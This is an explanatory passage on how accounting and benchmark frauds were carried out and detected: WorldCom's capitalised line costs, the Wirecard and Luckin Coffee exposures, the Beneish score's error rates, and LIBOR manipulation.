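On 17 April 2001 the managers responsible for line costs reported that they could not get near the first-quarter target. Nine days later WorldCom announced that its ratio of line costs to revenue was 42%. Scott Sullivan, the chief financial officer, had ordered staff to move $544 million of line costs into asset accounts. An employee had suggested something similar in July 2000, but the controller, David Myers, had agreed with a colleague that accounting rules did not allow it.

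WorldCom made similar transfers for four more quarters. The profits below come from an amended complaint by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices company accounts, and from Beresford and colleagues' investigation. The last column subtracts only the transfers, so it still includes the effects of WorldCom's other manipulations.

| Quarter | Moved to assets ($ million) | Reported pre-tax profit ($ million) | Profit without the transfer ($ million) |
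|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2001 | 544 | 988 | 444 |
| Q2 2001 | 560 | 159 | −401 |
| Q3 2001 | 743 | 845 | 102 |
| Q4 2001 | 841 | 401 | −440 |
| Q1 2002 | 818 | 240 | −578 |

Head office made the entries in the weeks after each quarter ended, when it knew how large the shortfall was. Staff called the new assets "prepaid capacity", but put some of them in accounts for furniture and fixtures. One manager learned the amounts from Post-it notes. In the second quarter WorldCom also moved $50 million from line costs to general overheads. This relabelling left profit unchanged and improved only the ratio of line costs to revenue.

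On 25 June 2002, WorldCom first admitted to $3.852 billion of improper transfers. That figure included some reserve releases, which is why it exceeds the $3.5 billion in the table. Beresford and colleagues eventually counted $9.25 billion of improper entries between 1999 and early 2002, including $7.3 billion related to line costs. Most of the rest inflated revenue or reduced other expenses.

Dozens of ledgers and reports had to change to match the transfers, so many people in the finance departments knew about them. Some refused to make the entries, and one started looking for another job. When a report reached the director of general accounting without the latest transfer in it, he emailed Myers: "Where do I sign my confession?" But nobody took effective action, because employees feared for their jobs and understood that the internal auditors reported to Sullivan. The objectors at Volkswagen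 faced a similar problem.

### How Cynthia Cooper's team found the entries

Cooper ran WorldCom's internal audit department, which mostly reviewed operations and left the financial statements to the outside auditor. Her team had come close to finding the fraud in December 2001, when it received a chart that attributed $2.3 billion of capital spending (spending on assets), about a third of the company's total, to "Corporate". One of her managers asked what sort of projects the money was for. Soon afterwards someone revised the chart to remove most of the amount, and the team did not pursue it.

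In late May 2002, a month after Ebbers resigned, Cooper brought forward a follow-up audit. On 29 May a finance director told her team that "prepaid capacity" explained part of the difference between several spending reports. He knew much more than he told them, but they now had a term to search for.

Myers emailed Cooper to suggest that capital spending was not worth auditing. On 11 June Sullivan gave her ten minutes to come to his office and explain what her team was doing, according to Time's *Cynthia Cooper*. She told him they were trying to reconcile a $3 billion difference between cash and accounting figures. He asked her to wait until the third quarter, and she refused.

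A delay could have let the fraud go undetected, because Sullivan had indicated that he planned to write off the inflated assets in a large restructuring charge later in 2002. The false entries would then have been hidden in a much bigger loss that investors already expected.

Cooper told CFO magazine that her team began working at night and behind closed doors, and ran so many searches that the accounting system started to crash. One of the auditors, Gene Morse, soon found large entries in round numbers. On 17 June Cooper and a colleague went from office to office asking for the supporting documents. The accountant who had made one of the entries sent the pair to her boss, who sent them to Myers. Myers admitted that he had no support for the entries and said they had been difficult to stop once they started.

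The board's audit committee still gave Sullivan a weekend to defend the accounting in writing. In a two-page paper, he explained why WorldCom had leased so much capacity, but not why the rules would allow it to treat the rent as an asset. KPMG, which had just become the outside auditor, rejected his argument. WorldCom fired him and announced the fraud on 25 June. Sullivan later pleaded guilty and testified against Ebbers, whom a jury convicted in 2005.

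The relabelling therefore lasted 14 months before it was confirmed, and the wider fraud a little over three years. An internal audit uncovered the relabelling. Cooper succeeded partly because she had the right to search the ledger and was willing to defy the man who supervised her department. The change of chief executive and outside auditor that spring probably helped too.

### Why the outside auditor missed it

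Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms, audited WorldCom until April 2002 and spent roughly 15,000 hours on the 2001 accounts. A WorldCom manager outside the audit department found the false entries in about ten minutes when he searched the computerised ledger in May 2002. Andersen had repeatedly asked for access to that ledger, but it accepted WorldCom's refusal without complaining to the board.

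Andersen mainly tested whether WorldCom had good procedures, and checked relatively few individual transactions. This can save a lot of work at an honest company, but it is a poor defence against executives who can override the procedures. In June 2001 the audit team met to consider how WorldCom's managers might commit fraud. They identified a significant risk that costs would be improperly recorded as assets, but judged it unlikely to happen and left their audit plan unchanged.

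The SEC's *In the Matter of Melvin Dick, CPA* (2008), a settled order against Andersen's lead partner, describes two basic checks that would have exposed the discrepancy:

- Andersen chose 23 construction projects to examine from a list worth $4.1 billion. WorldCom's own schedule showed $6.4 billion of additions to its assets. The false entries had never gone through the approval process for projects, so a sample of projects could not include them.
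- The line costs that Andersen tested were much larger than the line costs in the published accounts, because the schedules it received left out the false reductions. Nobody on the team compared the totals.

The partner neither admitted nor denied these findings. Andersen also stopped testing additions at the end of September, and WorldCom moved another $841 million after that.

WorldCom also misled its auditor. In August 2001, shortly before Andersen planned to examine construction accounts, staff moved the first quarter's $544 million out of them. They divided almost all of it into ten "assets" of exactly $54.4 million each.

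Andersen did receive one clear warning in October 2000, when WorldCom employees in Britain told Andersen's British team that American managers had ordered them to release $33.6 million of reserves without support. Andersen's American team accepted the managers' explanation. WorldCom paid Andersen about $50 million for consulting, tax and other work between 1999 and 2001, far more than it paid for the audits, and these fees gave Andersen a reason not to press too hard. But Beresford and colleagues found no evidence that Andersen knew about the fraud. Andersen collapsed in 2002, mainly because of its work for Enron, and economists later used the collapse to estimate how much fraud normally stays hidden.

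### Waste Management and AOL

Waste Management, an American rubbish company, inflated its profits in the 1990s partly by overstating how long its trucks would last and what they would then be worth. For example, a $100,000 truck that lasts ten years and ends up worthless costs $10,000 a year in depreciation. If the company assumes that the truck will last 12 years and then sell for $25,000, the annual charge falls to $6,250. This is closer to a false estimate than to relabelling, because the truck is real and recorded in the right account, but it also postpones costs.

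Andersen also audited this company, and here it had much less excuse. In *Arthur Andersen LLP*, the SEC concluded that Andersen knew, or was reckless in not knowing, that its favourable audit reports were materially false.

In the mid-1990s AOL, an internet provider, treated the cost of attracting subscribers, including the free disks it posted to potential customers, as an asset. The SEC later objected, but AOL had shown these costs on its balance sheet, so analysts could recalculate its profits and argue about the treatment in public. In 1996 the company dropped the practice and wrote off $385 million. WorldCom's investors could not recalculate its profits in this way, because the company mixed its line costs in with genuine equipment.

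### Checks that can expose relabelling

Comparing profit with cash is a common way to look for accounting fraud. It would have worked better on WorldCom's reserve releases, which raised profit without bringing in cash, than on its relabelled line costs. Relabelling raised reported operating cash along with profit, because companies report cash spent on assets separately. In the example above, moving 8 to assets would raise reported operating cash from 50 to 58, slightly more than the false profit of 57.2. An analyst would have to subtract capital spending to get back to 50, and even then a low figure might only mean that an honest company was building a network.

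Reported capital spending can be checked against approved projects, which Andersen failed to do, or against suppliers' sales. Like the records of the Tokyo fish auctions, a supplier's order book is outside the control of whoever is reporting. WorldCom told investors that it would spend about $5 billion on assets in 2002 while telling its engineers to keep to $2.4 billion. Two of its managers remembered sales staff from Nortel, an equipment maker, asking why Nortel was not getting its fair share of the spending.

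A ratio can also be suspiciously steady. In 2001, telephone companies were cutting prices and struggling with unused capacity, yet WorldCom reported line costs of about 42% of revenue quarter after quarter. Internal reports for the second half of the year put the real ratio between 48% and 51%. Andersen's auditors used software that looked for unusual changes, so the steady ratio reassured them. A steady ratio proves little alone, since some businesses really are stable, but in these market conditions it was a good reason to examine the entries behind it.

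### How well does the Beneish score work?

Messod Beneish, an accounting professor, combined several warning signs into a single score. It uses eight measures, most of which compare this year's accounts with last year's:

score = −4.84 + 0.920 × unpaid customer bills + 0.528 × profit margin + 0.404 × asset quality + 0.892 × sales growth + 0.115 × depreciation − 0.172 × overheads − 0.327 × debt + 4.679 × accruals

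The first seven measures are ratios that equal 1 if nothing has changed. Accruals, roughly the part of profit that has not arrived as cash, are divided by total assets. A company with no changes and no accruals scores −2.48, and a common threshold for suspicion is −1.78. Accruals worth 15% of assets would bring that company to the threshold.

WorldCom's transfers of line costs in 2001 probably did little to raise the company's score. The asset-quality measure leaves out property and equipment, which is where WorldCom put the costs. The margin measure rises when reported margins get worse, and WorldCom made the transfers to prevent that. The accruals measure does not count capital spending.

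Beneish (1999), in *The Detection of Earnings Manipulation*, reported that his model identified about half of the manipulators before the public found out. When he tested it on companies he had not used to build it, the model missed 50% of manipulators and wrongly flagged 7.2% of other firms, according to the CFA Institute (2013), an association of investment professionals.

Because known manipulators are rare, most flags are wrong at these error rates. If 10 companies out of 1,000 are manipulating their accounts, the score catches 5 and wrongly flags about 71 of the other 990, so only about one flag in 15 is correct. If just one company in 700 is a manipulator, there are about 100 false alarms for every manipulator caught.

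*The Cost of Fraud Prediction Errors* (Beneish and Vorst, 2021) found a similar problem in practice. It compared seven models, and even the best produced more than 100 false alarms for each fraud they caught. The paper concluded that all seven were too expensive for auditors to use. Newer models caught nearly twice as many frauds as Beneish's, but produced so many more false alarms that his remained the most economical for investors, according to the Kelley School of Business, where he teaches. Beneish was evaluating his own model, though the paper also found it too expensive for auditors.

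Nobody knows the true error rates, because researchers can test these models only against exposed frauds. Dechow (2011) points out that SEC cases are reliable examples of manipulation but leave out many manipulators, and that the agency may favour cases in which investors lost a lot of money. Some apparent false alarms may therefore be frauds that nobody has exposed.

Investors can tolerate more false alarms than auditors can. Beneish estimates that a manipulator's shares lose about 40% of their value in the quarter when the manipulation is discovered, while an investor who wrongly avoids an honest company gives up a quarterly return of about 2%. An auditor who follows up a flag has to open the ledger and ask for the supporting documents, as Cooper did, and most flagged companies will have them.

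## How did outsiders expose Wirecard and Luckin Coffee?

Unlike Cynthia Cooper at WorldCom, the people who first doubted the accounts of Wirecard, a German payments company, and Luckin Coffee, a Chinese café chain, could not search the companies' ledgers. They were mostly journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) who worked from public filings, leaked papers and, in Luckin's case, thousands of hours of counting customers. Luckin admitted to false sales two months after the count became public. At Wirecard, more than five years passed between the first articles questioning its accounts and the discovery that €1.9 billion was missing.

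### Why it pays to look for inflated accounts

A short seller borrows shares, sells them, and later buys the same number to return to the lender. Suppose an investor borrows 1,000 shares and sells them for €100 each. If the price falls to €40, buying them back costs €40,000, so the investor keeps €60,000, less the fee for borrowing. If the price rises to €180, the investor loses €80,000, plus the fee. The potential loss is unlimited because the share price can keep rising.

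Most people close to a listed company gain when its shares rise, and the company pays its own auditor. A short seller profits when the shares fall, and can afford research that nobody else would pay for. Some short sellers publish what they find to bring the price down sooner. But they also profit if a false accusation brings it down.

### How partners and trustees supported Wirecard's profits

Wirecard handled card payments for shops and websites, which requires a licence. It said it had none outside the EU and therefore relied on partner companies, the largest of them in Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines. ESMA's *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020), an inquiry by the EU's securities regulator, describes how this business entered the accounts. With made-up amounts, it worked like this:

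1. A merchant paid a partner a fee of €3 on a sale of €100.
2. Wirecard recorded the whole €3 as its own revenue and the partner's share, perhaps €1, as a cost. That left a profit of €2.
3. Wirecard had promised to cover the partner's losses, for example when a sale fell through. As security, the partner held back money it owed Wirecard, or cash went into an escrow account that a trustee managed.

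Invented sales normally leave a company short of cash, but the third step allowed Wirecard to say that the cash was with the trustee.

Wirecard's reported revenue grew from €272 million in 2010 to €2 billion in 2018. According to internal documents obtained by the Financial Times, the three partners supplied more than half of its revenue in 2016 and 95% of its profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. The €1.9 billion that later turned out to be missing was more than the total net profit of about €1.4 billion that Wirecard had reported from 2010 to 2018.

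### From the first doubts to a ban on short selling

In April 2015 the Financial Times began questioning Wirecard's accounting, including its treatment of the partner business, in a blog series called "House of Wirecard". That November it checked Wirecard's €340 million purchase of payment businesses in India against Indian company filings and found discrepancies that made the price hard to explain.

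In February 2016 a group calling itself Zatarra Research and Investigations accused Wirecard of fraud, corruption, money laundering and involvement in illegal gambling. The German financial regulator, BaFin, responded by investigating investors it suspected of using the report to manipulate Wirecard's share price. In September a whistleblower wrote to FREP, the panel that examined listed companies' accounts before BaFin stepped in, about the sums that the payments business owed and was due. FREP was already examining Wirecard's 2014 accounts, which it had picked by rotation. It finished in December and found nothing wrong.

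Wirecard joined the DAX, the index of Germany's 30 largest listed companies, in September 2018. By then Pav Gill, a lawyer who had worked in its Singapore office, had seen evidence of false contracts there, and his documents reached the Financial Times. In January 2019 the newspaper reported that staff had invented and backdated contracts and moved money in circles through outside companies. This was much stronger evidence than the earlier articles had offered, because forged contracts are harder to explain innocently than a high price paid for an Indian business.

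The evidence still concerned a small part of the company. In March, Wirecard announced that its law firm's inquiry in Singapore had found errors worth €1.5 million, about a thousandth of its 2017 revenue. Three days later, the Financial Times questioned whether the customers of Wirecard's partner business existed.

BaFin responded to the January articles by asking FREP on 15 February to examine Wirecard's accounts for the first half of 2018. On 18 February it also banned short selling of Wirecard's shares for two months, and in April it filed a criminal complaint against several investors and two journalists for suspected market manipulation.

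BaFin had some reason to be suspicious of short sellers, since anyone who knew when an article would appear could make money from it, and ESMA endorsed the short-selling ban at the time. But BaFin was much quicker to investigate short sellers' motives than to find out whether a trustee's account contained any money, which didn't depend on those motives. ESMA later found that BaFin and FREP should have extended the examination to the partner business well before October 2019. BaFin and FREP also disagreed about which of them should deal with suspected fraud, and some of BaFin's market-abuse staff had traded in Wirecard securities.

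### Why asking the banks settled the matter

In October 2019 the Financial Times published further evidence about the partner business. It had contacted 34 supposed customers of one partner and found reasons to doubt the records. Wirecard then hired the accounting firm KPMG to investigate.

KPMG could not establish whether Wirecard's partner business had handled the volumes that Wirecard claimed, as NZ Herald's *KPMG unable to verify Wirecard's third-party profits* reported. According to KPMG's *Report Concerning the Independent Special Investigation* (2020), the investigators received no transaction data, no contracts between the partners and the merchants, and no bank statements or bank confirmations for the escrow accounts for 2016 to 2018. They traced €85 million that two partners had paid into accounts at Wirecard's own bank, but €250 million had gone the other way as unsecured credit.

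Wirecard presented KPMG's findings as good news. In *KPMG delivers report on special investigation* (2020), Wirecard told investors that KPMG had identified no incriminating evidence of false accounts. Five days later, in *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020), it said that the partner revenues had been "verified" and listed balance confirmations from the partners and trustees among the documents it had supplied. But an investigator should not have relied on those confirmations, because if the business was a sham, the partners and trustees might have been part of it.

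In June 2020, the banks replied to Wirecard's regular auditor, EY, which was checking the 2019 accounts. They said the confirmations for €1.9 billion were forgeries, and EY told Wirecard this on 16 June. Wirecard conceded on 22 June that the money probably did not exist, and filed for insolvency on 25 June.

For years, Wirecard answered its critics with business explanations, such as that the Indian company had good prospects or that the partners' customers had changed their names. A bank balance is much less open to argument. The bank keeps its own records and has no stake in the customer's share price, and asking it takes little effort. But the banks would not have told a journalist a client's balance, so the outsiders needed an auditor to ask on their behalf. EY had approved Wirecard's 2018 accounts without reservation in April 2019, a day after the Financial Times described how much of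 the profit came from three partners.

Journalists raised the suspicion of fraud, an insider supplied the first strong evidence, and an audit confirmed it. The confirmation came five years and two months after the first suspicion. Detection took even longer if the false entries began before April 2015.

### The trial in Munich

Wirecard's former chief executive, Markus Braun, has been on trial with two other former managers since December 2022. The court plans to give its verdict on 14 January 2027, and prosecutors were due to make their closing speech on 10 December 2026, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Wirecard*, a news-agency report from the trial's 298th day. (It puts the missing sum at €1.7 billion, not €1.9 billion.)

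The main dispute is about who knew. Oliver Bellenhaus, who ran Wirecard's business in Dubai, has largely confirmed the charges. The former chief accountant denies taking part. Braun says the partner business was real and that others, led by Jan Marsalek, diverted the proceeds without Braun's knowledge. Marsalek, a board member, vanished in 2020. In September the presiding judge said the court had found no sign that the partner business existed, and called Braun's theory speculation (Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess*).

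### Counting customers at Luckin Coffee

Luckin listed its shares on Nasdaq in May 2019, but American regulators could not see its accounting documents in China, so outsiders who wanted to check its reported sales had to measure sales themselves. The Wire China's *The Big China Short* (2020) reports that the Chinese government routinely refused requests for such documents on grounds of state secrecy.

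On 31 January 2020 Muddy Waters, an American short-selling firm, published *Luckin Coffee* (2020), an 89-page study by anonymous researchers. Muddy Waters called the study credible and disclosed that it had bet against Luckin's shares, which fell 11% that day (The China Project's *Luckin Coffee denies fraud allegations that sent stock price tumbling* (2020)). The firm's head, Carson Block, has declined to say who did the research.

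The researchers sent 92 full-time and 1,418 part-time workers to film Luckin's cafés from opening to closing time. They chose cafés in roughly the same mix of cities and locations, such as offices and shopping centres, as the whole chain. They discarded any day with more than ten minutes of video missing, and Luckin's staff asked some observers to leave, so only 54% of the attempts succeeded. These produced 11,260 hours of video, covering 981 full days at 620 of Luckin's 4,507 cafés.

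The workers counted each customer who collected an order, and each paper bag that a courier took away. Some orders filled more than one bag, so the count was more likely to be too high than too low. The researchers also collected 25,843 customer receipts, which showed how many items people bought and what they paid. Their estimate went like this:

1. The cafés averaged 251.2 orders on weekdays and 199.4 on weekend days. Allowing for cafés that closed at weekends, this came to 230 orders a day.
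2. The receipts showed 1.14 items per order, so a typical café sold about 263 items a day. Luckin had reported 444 for the third quarter of 2019, which is 69% more.
3. Luckin had reported an average price of 11.2 yuan per item. The receipts put it at about 10.

Multiplying items sold by price gives daily sales per café of about 4,970 yuan using Luckin's figures and 2,630 yuan using the researchers'. If the researchers' figure is right, 47% of the sales Luckin reported did not exist.

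Chance cannot explain a gap this large. To sell 444 items a day, the average café would have needed about 389 orders. If cafés typically differed from the average by 150 orders, random variation would shift the average of 620 cafés by only about six. A biased sample is a more serious worry, but the sampled cafés were older than the chain as a whole, and older cafés have had more time to win regular customers, so their age probably raised the count. The researchers also had to compare a count from the fourth quarter with a report about the third. The third quarter had probably not been busier, because Luckin's app had 11% fewer users per café then than during the count.

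### Order numbers that skipped

Luckin's customers ordered through the app and received a pick-up number. The numbers originally rose by one with each order, so an investor could work out a café's orders for the day by buying one coffee when it opened and another when it closed, then subtracting the first number from the second. A notice to café managers said that from 23 November 2019 the numbers would skip at random.

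The researchers placed those two orders on 151 of the days they had filmed and compared the number of orders the app implied with their own count. The app's figure was always higher, by an average of 106 orders a day. At a Shanghai café one Monday, for example, the app implied 609 orders, while the observers counted 377.

The study puts the average excess at 72%, but this seems to be an average of the cafés' individual percentages, which gives quiet cafés a lot of weight. In the first 77 entries on its list, the excess is about 44% of all orders counted. The skipped numbers are therefore a poor guide to how much revenue Luckin invented. They are better evidence that Luckin wanted to mislead anyone counting its orders, although a chain might also scramble order numbers to hide its sales from competitors.

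### What Luckin had invented

Luckin denied all the allegations, and another short seller, Citron Research, defended the company (Ding 2020, *Luckin Refutes Short Seller's Fraud Allegations*). In early April, after an internal investigation, Luckin admitted that it had greatly overstated its sales.

Much of the false revenue came from vouchers. Companies and individuals linked to Luckin bought vouchers for large numbers of drinks, and Luckin recorded sales of coffee that nobody drank. Luckin could have funded these purchases itself. Suppose it pays a friendly supplier 10 million yuan for goods that never arrive, and the supplier passes the money to a firm that spends it on vouchers. Luckin's revenue and costs both rise by 10 million yuan, so its overall loss doesn't change. If it records the payment as advertising, its cafés also look more profitable, because advertising does not count as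 a cost of running a café. The anonymous researchers suspected something like this because outside tracking suggested that Luckin had overstated its advertising costs by more than 150%.

In December 2020 Luckin agreed to pay $180 million to settle SEC charges, without admitting or denying them. The SEC alleged that the company had invented more than $300 million of sales between April 2019 and January 2020, and had inflated its expenses by more than $190 million to hide this. It put the overstatement for the third quarter of 2019 at about 45%, apparently as a share of reported revenue. The 47% from the café count is close to this, though partly by luck, because the two figures do not cover exactly the same revenue. The researchers dated the start of the fraud to the third quarter, but by the SEC's dates it began in April and took about a year to detect.

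### Do short sellers raise too many false alarms?

Short sellers were right about the central allegation in both cases, but the cases are famous for that reason. A count of exposed frauds leaves out the honest companies that short sellers attacked.

The wider evidence on short sellers is mixed. *Short Sellers and Financial Misconduct* (Karpoff and Lou, 2010) studied American companies that had misrepresented their accounts, and found that bets against them built up over the 19 months before the public found out. This suggests that short sellers are good at spotting fraud, but the study started from known cases, so it cannot show how many of their accusations are false. *Short and Distort* (Mitts, 2020) looked at 1,720 attacks published online under pseudonyms. Share prices typically fell and then sharply recovered, as one would expect if many of the attacks were manipulation. Short sellers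 who sign their reports have more to lose, because investors will remember if they were wrong. Neither study gives the share of short sellers' reports that prove correct.

A regulator can decide what to do with a particular report without knowing that share, if the report contains claims that someone else can test. The Luckin researchers pointed out that each café had eight surveillance cameras, so an auditor could pick days at random, watch the recordings and compare them with the order records. BaFin could not have checked every accusation in the Zatarra report so easily. But the Financial Times had named Wirecard's partners, and an auditor could have asked the trustees' banks for the balances at any time.

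## Why did false LIBOR submissions go unpunished for years?

Researchers who doubted Luckin's sales could count its customers, but nobody could check LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, that way because it was an average of what banks thought they would have to pay to borrow, whether or not they had borrowed anything. More than $300 trillion of financial contracts depended on it by 2007. By 2005, Barclays traders were already asking colleagues to adjust the bank's figures. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2008 that banks might be understating their borrowing costs, but no bank paid a penalty until June 2012.

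### How 16 opinions became one rate

The British Bankers' Association (BBA), a trade body that no regulator supervised, ran LIBOR and wrote its rules. Every working day, each bank on a panel submitted the rate at which it could borrow a "reasonable" amount from other banks, without collateral, just before 11 a.m. The 16 banks on the dollar panel gave rates for 15 loan lengths, from overnight to a year. A bank claiming it could borrow $100 million for three months at 3.5% did not have to produce any evidence (Hou and Skeie, 2014, *LIBOR*).

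For each loan length, the BBA's agent discarded the four highest and four lowest submissions and averaged the other eight. This limited the effect of an absurd figure, but a single bank could still move the result. Suppose one bank's honest answer is 3.10% and it submits 3.00% instead:

| | Lowest four | Middle eight | Highest four | LIBOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 2.98, 3.00, 3.01, 3.02 | 3.04, 3.05, 3.06, 3.07, 3.08, 3.09, 3.10, 3.11 | 3.12, 3.13, 3.15, 3.18 | 3.075% |
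| False | 2.98, 3.00, 3.00, 3.01 | 3.02, 3.04, 3.05, 3.06, 3.07, 3.08, 3.09, 3.11 | 3.12, 3.13, 3.15, 3.18 | 3.065% |

The bank's own figure no longer counts, but it has pushed another bank's 3.02% into the middle eight in place of its 3.10%. The average therefore falls by 0.08 ÷ 8 = 0.01 percentage points. On a $10 billion contract that pays three months' interest, that is worth:

$10 billion × 0.0001 × ¼ = $250,000

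Submitting 3.02% would have had the same effect, so the bank would have gained nothing by going lower. Barclays' traders understood the formula well enough that on some days they asked for a submission that would get the bank "kicked out" of the average.

### Trading profits and reputation

The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) describes in detail what happened at Barclays in its *Order Instituting Proceedings Pursuant to Sections 6(c) and 6(d)* (2012). The order is a negotiated settlement, but it quotes many emails and recorded calls from the time.

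From at least mid-2005, traders who held contracts tied to LIBOR tried to increase their profits by asking the bank's submitters, the employees who chose its submissions, for a higher or lower figure, depending on what the traders held that day. They did the same with Euribor, a similar rate for euros, and sometimes coordinated with traders at other banks. In September 2006, one trader told a submitter that he had 50 billion depending on that day's one-month Euribor. A change of 0.01 percentage points would have been worth about €417,000.

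Barclays' managers wanted instead to change how the bank itself looked, since the BBA published every bank's submission. Banks began lending less to each other in August 2007, and on 3 September Bloomberg asked in an article why Barclays was reporting such high borrowing costs. Senior managers in the bank's treasury then told submitters not to stick their "head above the parapet", which in practice meant staying within 0.10 percentage points of other banks' submissions. The CFTC found no evidence that the managers did this to move LIBOR itself.

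Barclays later pointed out that its submissions were often among the highest on the panel. But as Hou and Skeie note, a bank can submit a higher rate than its rivals and still understate its own borrowing cost.

### Comparing LIBOR with the price of default insurance

On 29 May 2008 The Wall Street Journal published a statistical study that compared banks' LIBOR submissions with the prices of credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults. In principle, a bank's borrowing rate should roughly equal the risk-free interest rate plus the cost of insuring against its default. If the risk-free rate is 2.5% and the insurance costs 0.9% a year, a submission of 2.7% looks about 0.7 percentage points too low.

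According to a passage reproduced in FinanceProfessorBlog's *Study Casts Doubt on Key Rate* (2008), the two measures began to diverge in late January, and the gap was widest for Citigroup, WestLB, HBOS, JPMorgan Chase and UBS. CJR's *Opening Bell* (2008) reported that the analysis put Citigroup's understatement at 0.83 points.

Three academics had reviewed the Journal's study, but it had weaknesses. Salmon, in *Defending Libor*, objected that the Journal had not tested its formula on data from before the crisis. He quoted a critic who calculated that the formula would have made LIBOR look too low even then. Salmon also argued that banks might trust one another more than buyers of default insurance trusted them. JPMorgan, itself one of the banks under suspicion, disputed the method too.

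Later estimates were much smaller than the Journal's. Fortune's *Barclays the biggest Libor liar* (2012) describes an academic study that put Barclays' under-reporting between August 2007 and August 2008 at 0.08 points, and another bank's at 0.12. The Journal was right to be suspicious, but its method could not reliably measure the size of a bank's under-reporting.

### Submissions that hardly moved

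Rosa Abrantes-Metz and colleagues looked for signs of collusion in the submissions themselves. Banks' borrowing costs differ and change over time, so honest submissions should too, but the actual submissions often clustered together and hardly moved. *Essays on Libor Manipulation* (Youle, 2014) found that more than 40% of three-month dollar submissions were identical to the same bank's figure the day before.

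Abrantes-Metz and colleagues found suspicious patterns but no definite evidence of manipulation. Before the financial crisis, interest rates were stable and large banks seemed about equally safe, so honest banks would often have submitted the same number. By contrast, honest reports of female sperm whales' lengths could not have clustered at the legal minimum, and researchers had true measurements to prove it.

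Connan Snider and Thomas Youle designed a more specific test, first published in 2010. A bank trying to lower the average has no reason to submit a rate below the fourth-lowest submission, and a very low rate is more likely to attract attention. Manipulated submissions should therefore cluster around the fourth-lowest and be scarce just below it. A bank worried only about its reputation would have no reason to aim for that point.

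Snider and Youle fitted a model to the banks' past submissions to estimate how many to expect just below the fourth-lowest of the other banks' figures. In the model, similar banks could move together, but no bank had a reason to follow whichever one happened to be fourth-lowest. Between January 2005 and July 2007, 6.7% of actual submissions fell within 0.01 points below the fourth-lowest figure, compared with 14.1% in the model. From October 2009 to January 2011, the actual and modelled shares were almost the same.

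This is good evidence that trading positions influenced submissions, but it cannot show which submissions were false, because the test pools many days. The test can also implicate honest banks, since manipulating banks may cluster around an honest bank whose submission happens to be fourth-lowest. In simulations, one version of the test flagged manipulating banks 29–60% of the time and an honest bank 10–29% of the time.

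The pattern was strongest before the crisis, when manipulation could do the least damage. The gap between the two trimming points then averaged 3.4 hundredths of a percentage point, so a bank moving from the top of the panel to the bottom would have changed LIBOR by about 0.4 hundredths. In the months around the collapse of Lehman Brothers in September 2008, the gap averaged 48 hundredths, and the same move would have changed LIBOR by 6 hundredths. Youle later estimated that trading motives lowered LIBOR by about 0.08 percentage points after the crisis began, though that figure depends heavily on a model of how banks behave.

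### Why the early tests were inconclusive

The crisis had disrupted the relationships between interest rates that the tests relied on. A gap between LIBOR and another rate could mean that banks were lying, or that lenders were hoarding cash and making hardly any loans.

There were few public records of real loans to check LIBOR submissions against. In *Recent Concerns Regarding LIBOR's Credibility*, an internal report at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Cheun and Raskin (2008) described how analysts had compared LIBOR with a Federal Reserve series on dollar deposits. Some of these analysts later realised that the series was also based on a broker's indicative quotes, not actual loans.

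The banks' reaction to publicity was a better clue. On 16 April 2008 the Wall Street Journal published its first article questioning LIBOR, and three-month dollar LIBOR rose by 0.17 percentage points in two days. *Libor Surges After Scrutiny Does, Too* (Mollenkamp 2008) reported that banks might be responding to the attention. A newspaper article should not raise banks' borrowing costs so quickly, although other news could have contributed to the rise.

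### What regulators had been told by 2008

In November 2007 a senior Barclays manager told the BBA that panel banks, including Barclays, were submitting rates that were too low. The next month a Barclays compliance officer told the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's financial regulator, about "problematic actions" by some banks. Neither employee disclosed that Barclays' managers had ordered lower submissions.

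On 11 April 2008 a Barclays employee told an analyst at the New York Fed, "So we know that we're not posting, um, an honest Libor," according to The Independent. He explained that high submissions had attracted unwanted attention and hurt the share price. His explanation is hard to reconcile with the CFTC's finding that Barclays employees did not explain this motive in their routine calls with regulators. Barclays provided the transcript of the conversation, and the New York Fed (2012) did not vouch for its accuracy.

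By May, brokers and bank staff had told the New York Fed that many panel banks were offering to borrow at rates up to 0.25 percentage points above their own submissions for the same loan length on the same day. This evidence was second-hand but more direct than a comparison with default insurance. Cheun and Raskin did not think trading profits were the main cause of the recent false figures. They may have been right about the crisis, but traders had been making their requests for years.

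On 1 June Timothy Geithner, who led the New York Fed, sent the governor of the Bank of England a list of proposed reforms, including audits of submissions. The New York Fed had no authority over LIBOR, and the BBA, which did, was run for the banks. The BBA finished its own review in August and kept the process unchanged after panel banks expressed confidence in their submissions. Barclays took part in the review while its managers' instruction was still in force.

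In October, after the Bank of England asked about Barclays' relatively high submissions, Barclays told its submitters to move "within the pack". The CFTC does not report that the Bank of England requested this.

Officials mostly treated LIBOR as a badly designed survey, though they also had reason to investigate possible fraud. They were trying to contain a banking crisis and may have worried that exposing banks' true borrowing costs would make it worse.

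### How messages gave the proof

Investigators later obtained the banks' emails, instant messages and recorded calls. Barclays' traders had made little effort to hide their requests for false submissions. Some shouted across the trading floor to check that nobody else wanted the rate moved the other way, and a few set calendar reminders to make their requests.

The FSA compared about 100 requests with what Barclays submitted and found that they were consistent about 70% of the time, according to Youle. Some would have matched by chance, so the most convincing messages are those in which submitters stated both the figure they believed and the one they were using:

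| Date | Motive | Rate the submitter thought right | Rate chosen | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2006 | Trading | "91" (last two digits) | "90" | 0.01 |
| 29 November 2007 | Reputation | 5.50% | 5.30% | 0.20 |
| Early December 2007 | Reputation | About 5.45% | 5.30% | 0.15 |
| April 2008 | Reputation | 2.98% | 2.74% | 0.24 |

No statistical test could have distinguished the first of these from an honest difference of opinion.

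On 27 June 2012, Barclays agreed to pay about $454 million to American and British authorities, seven years after the earliest conduct the settlement covered. Over the next 16 months, UBS, Royal Bank of Scotland and Rabobank agreed to pay another $3.2 billion in total. Insiders and statistical anomalies had already drawn attention to the low rates banks submitted during the financial crisis, but traders' requests for submissions that suited their positions became clear mainly when investigators read their messages.

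### Why the UK Supreme Court quashed two convictions

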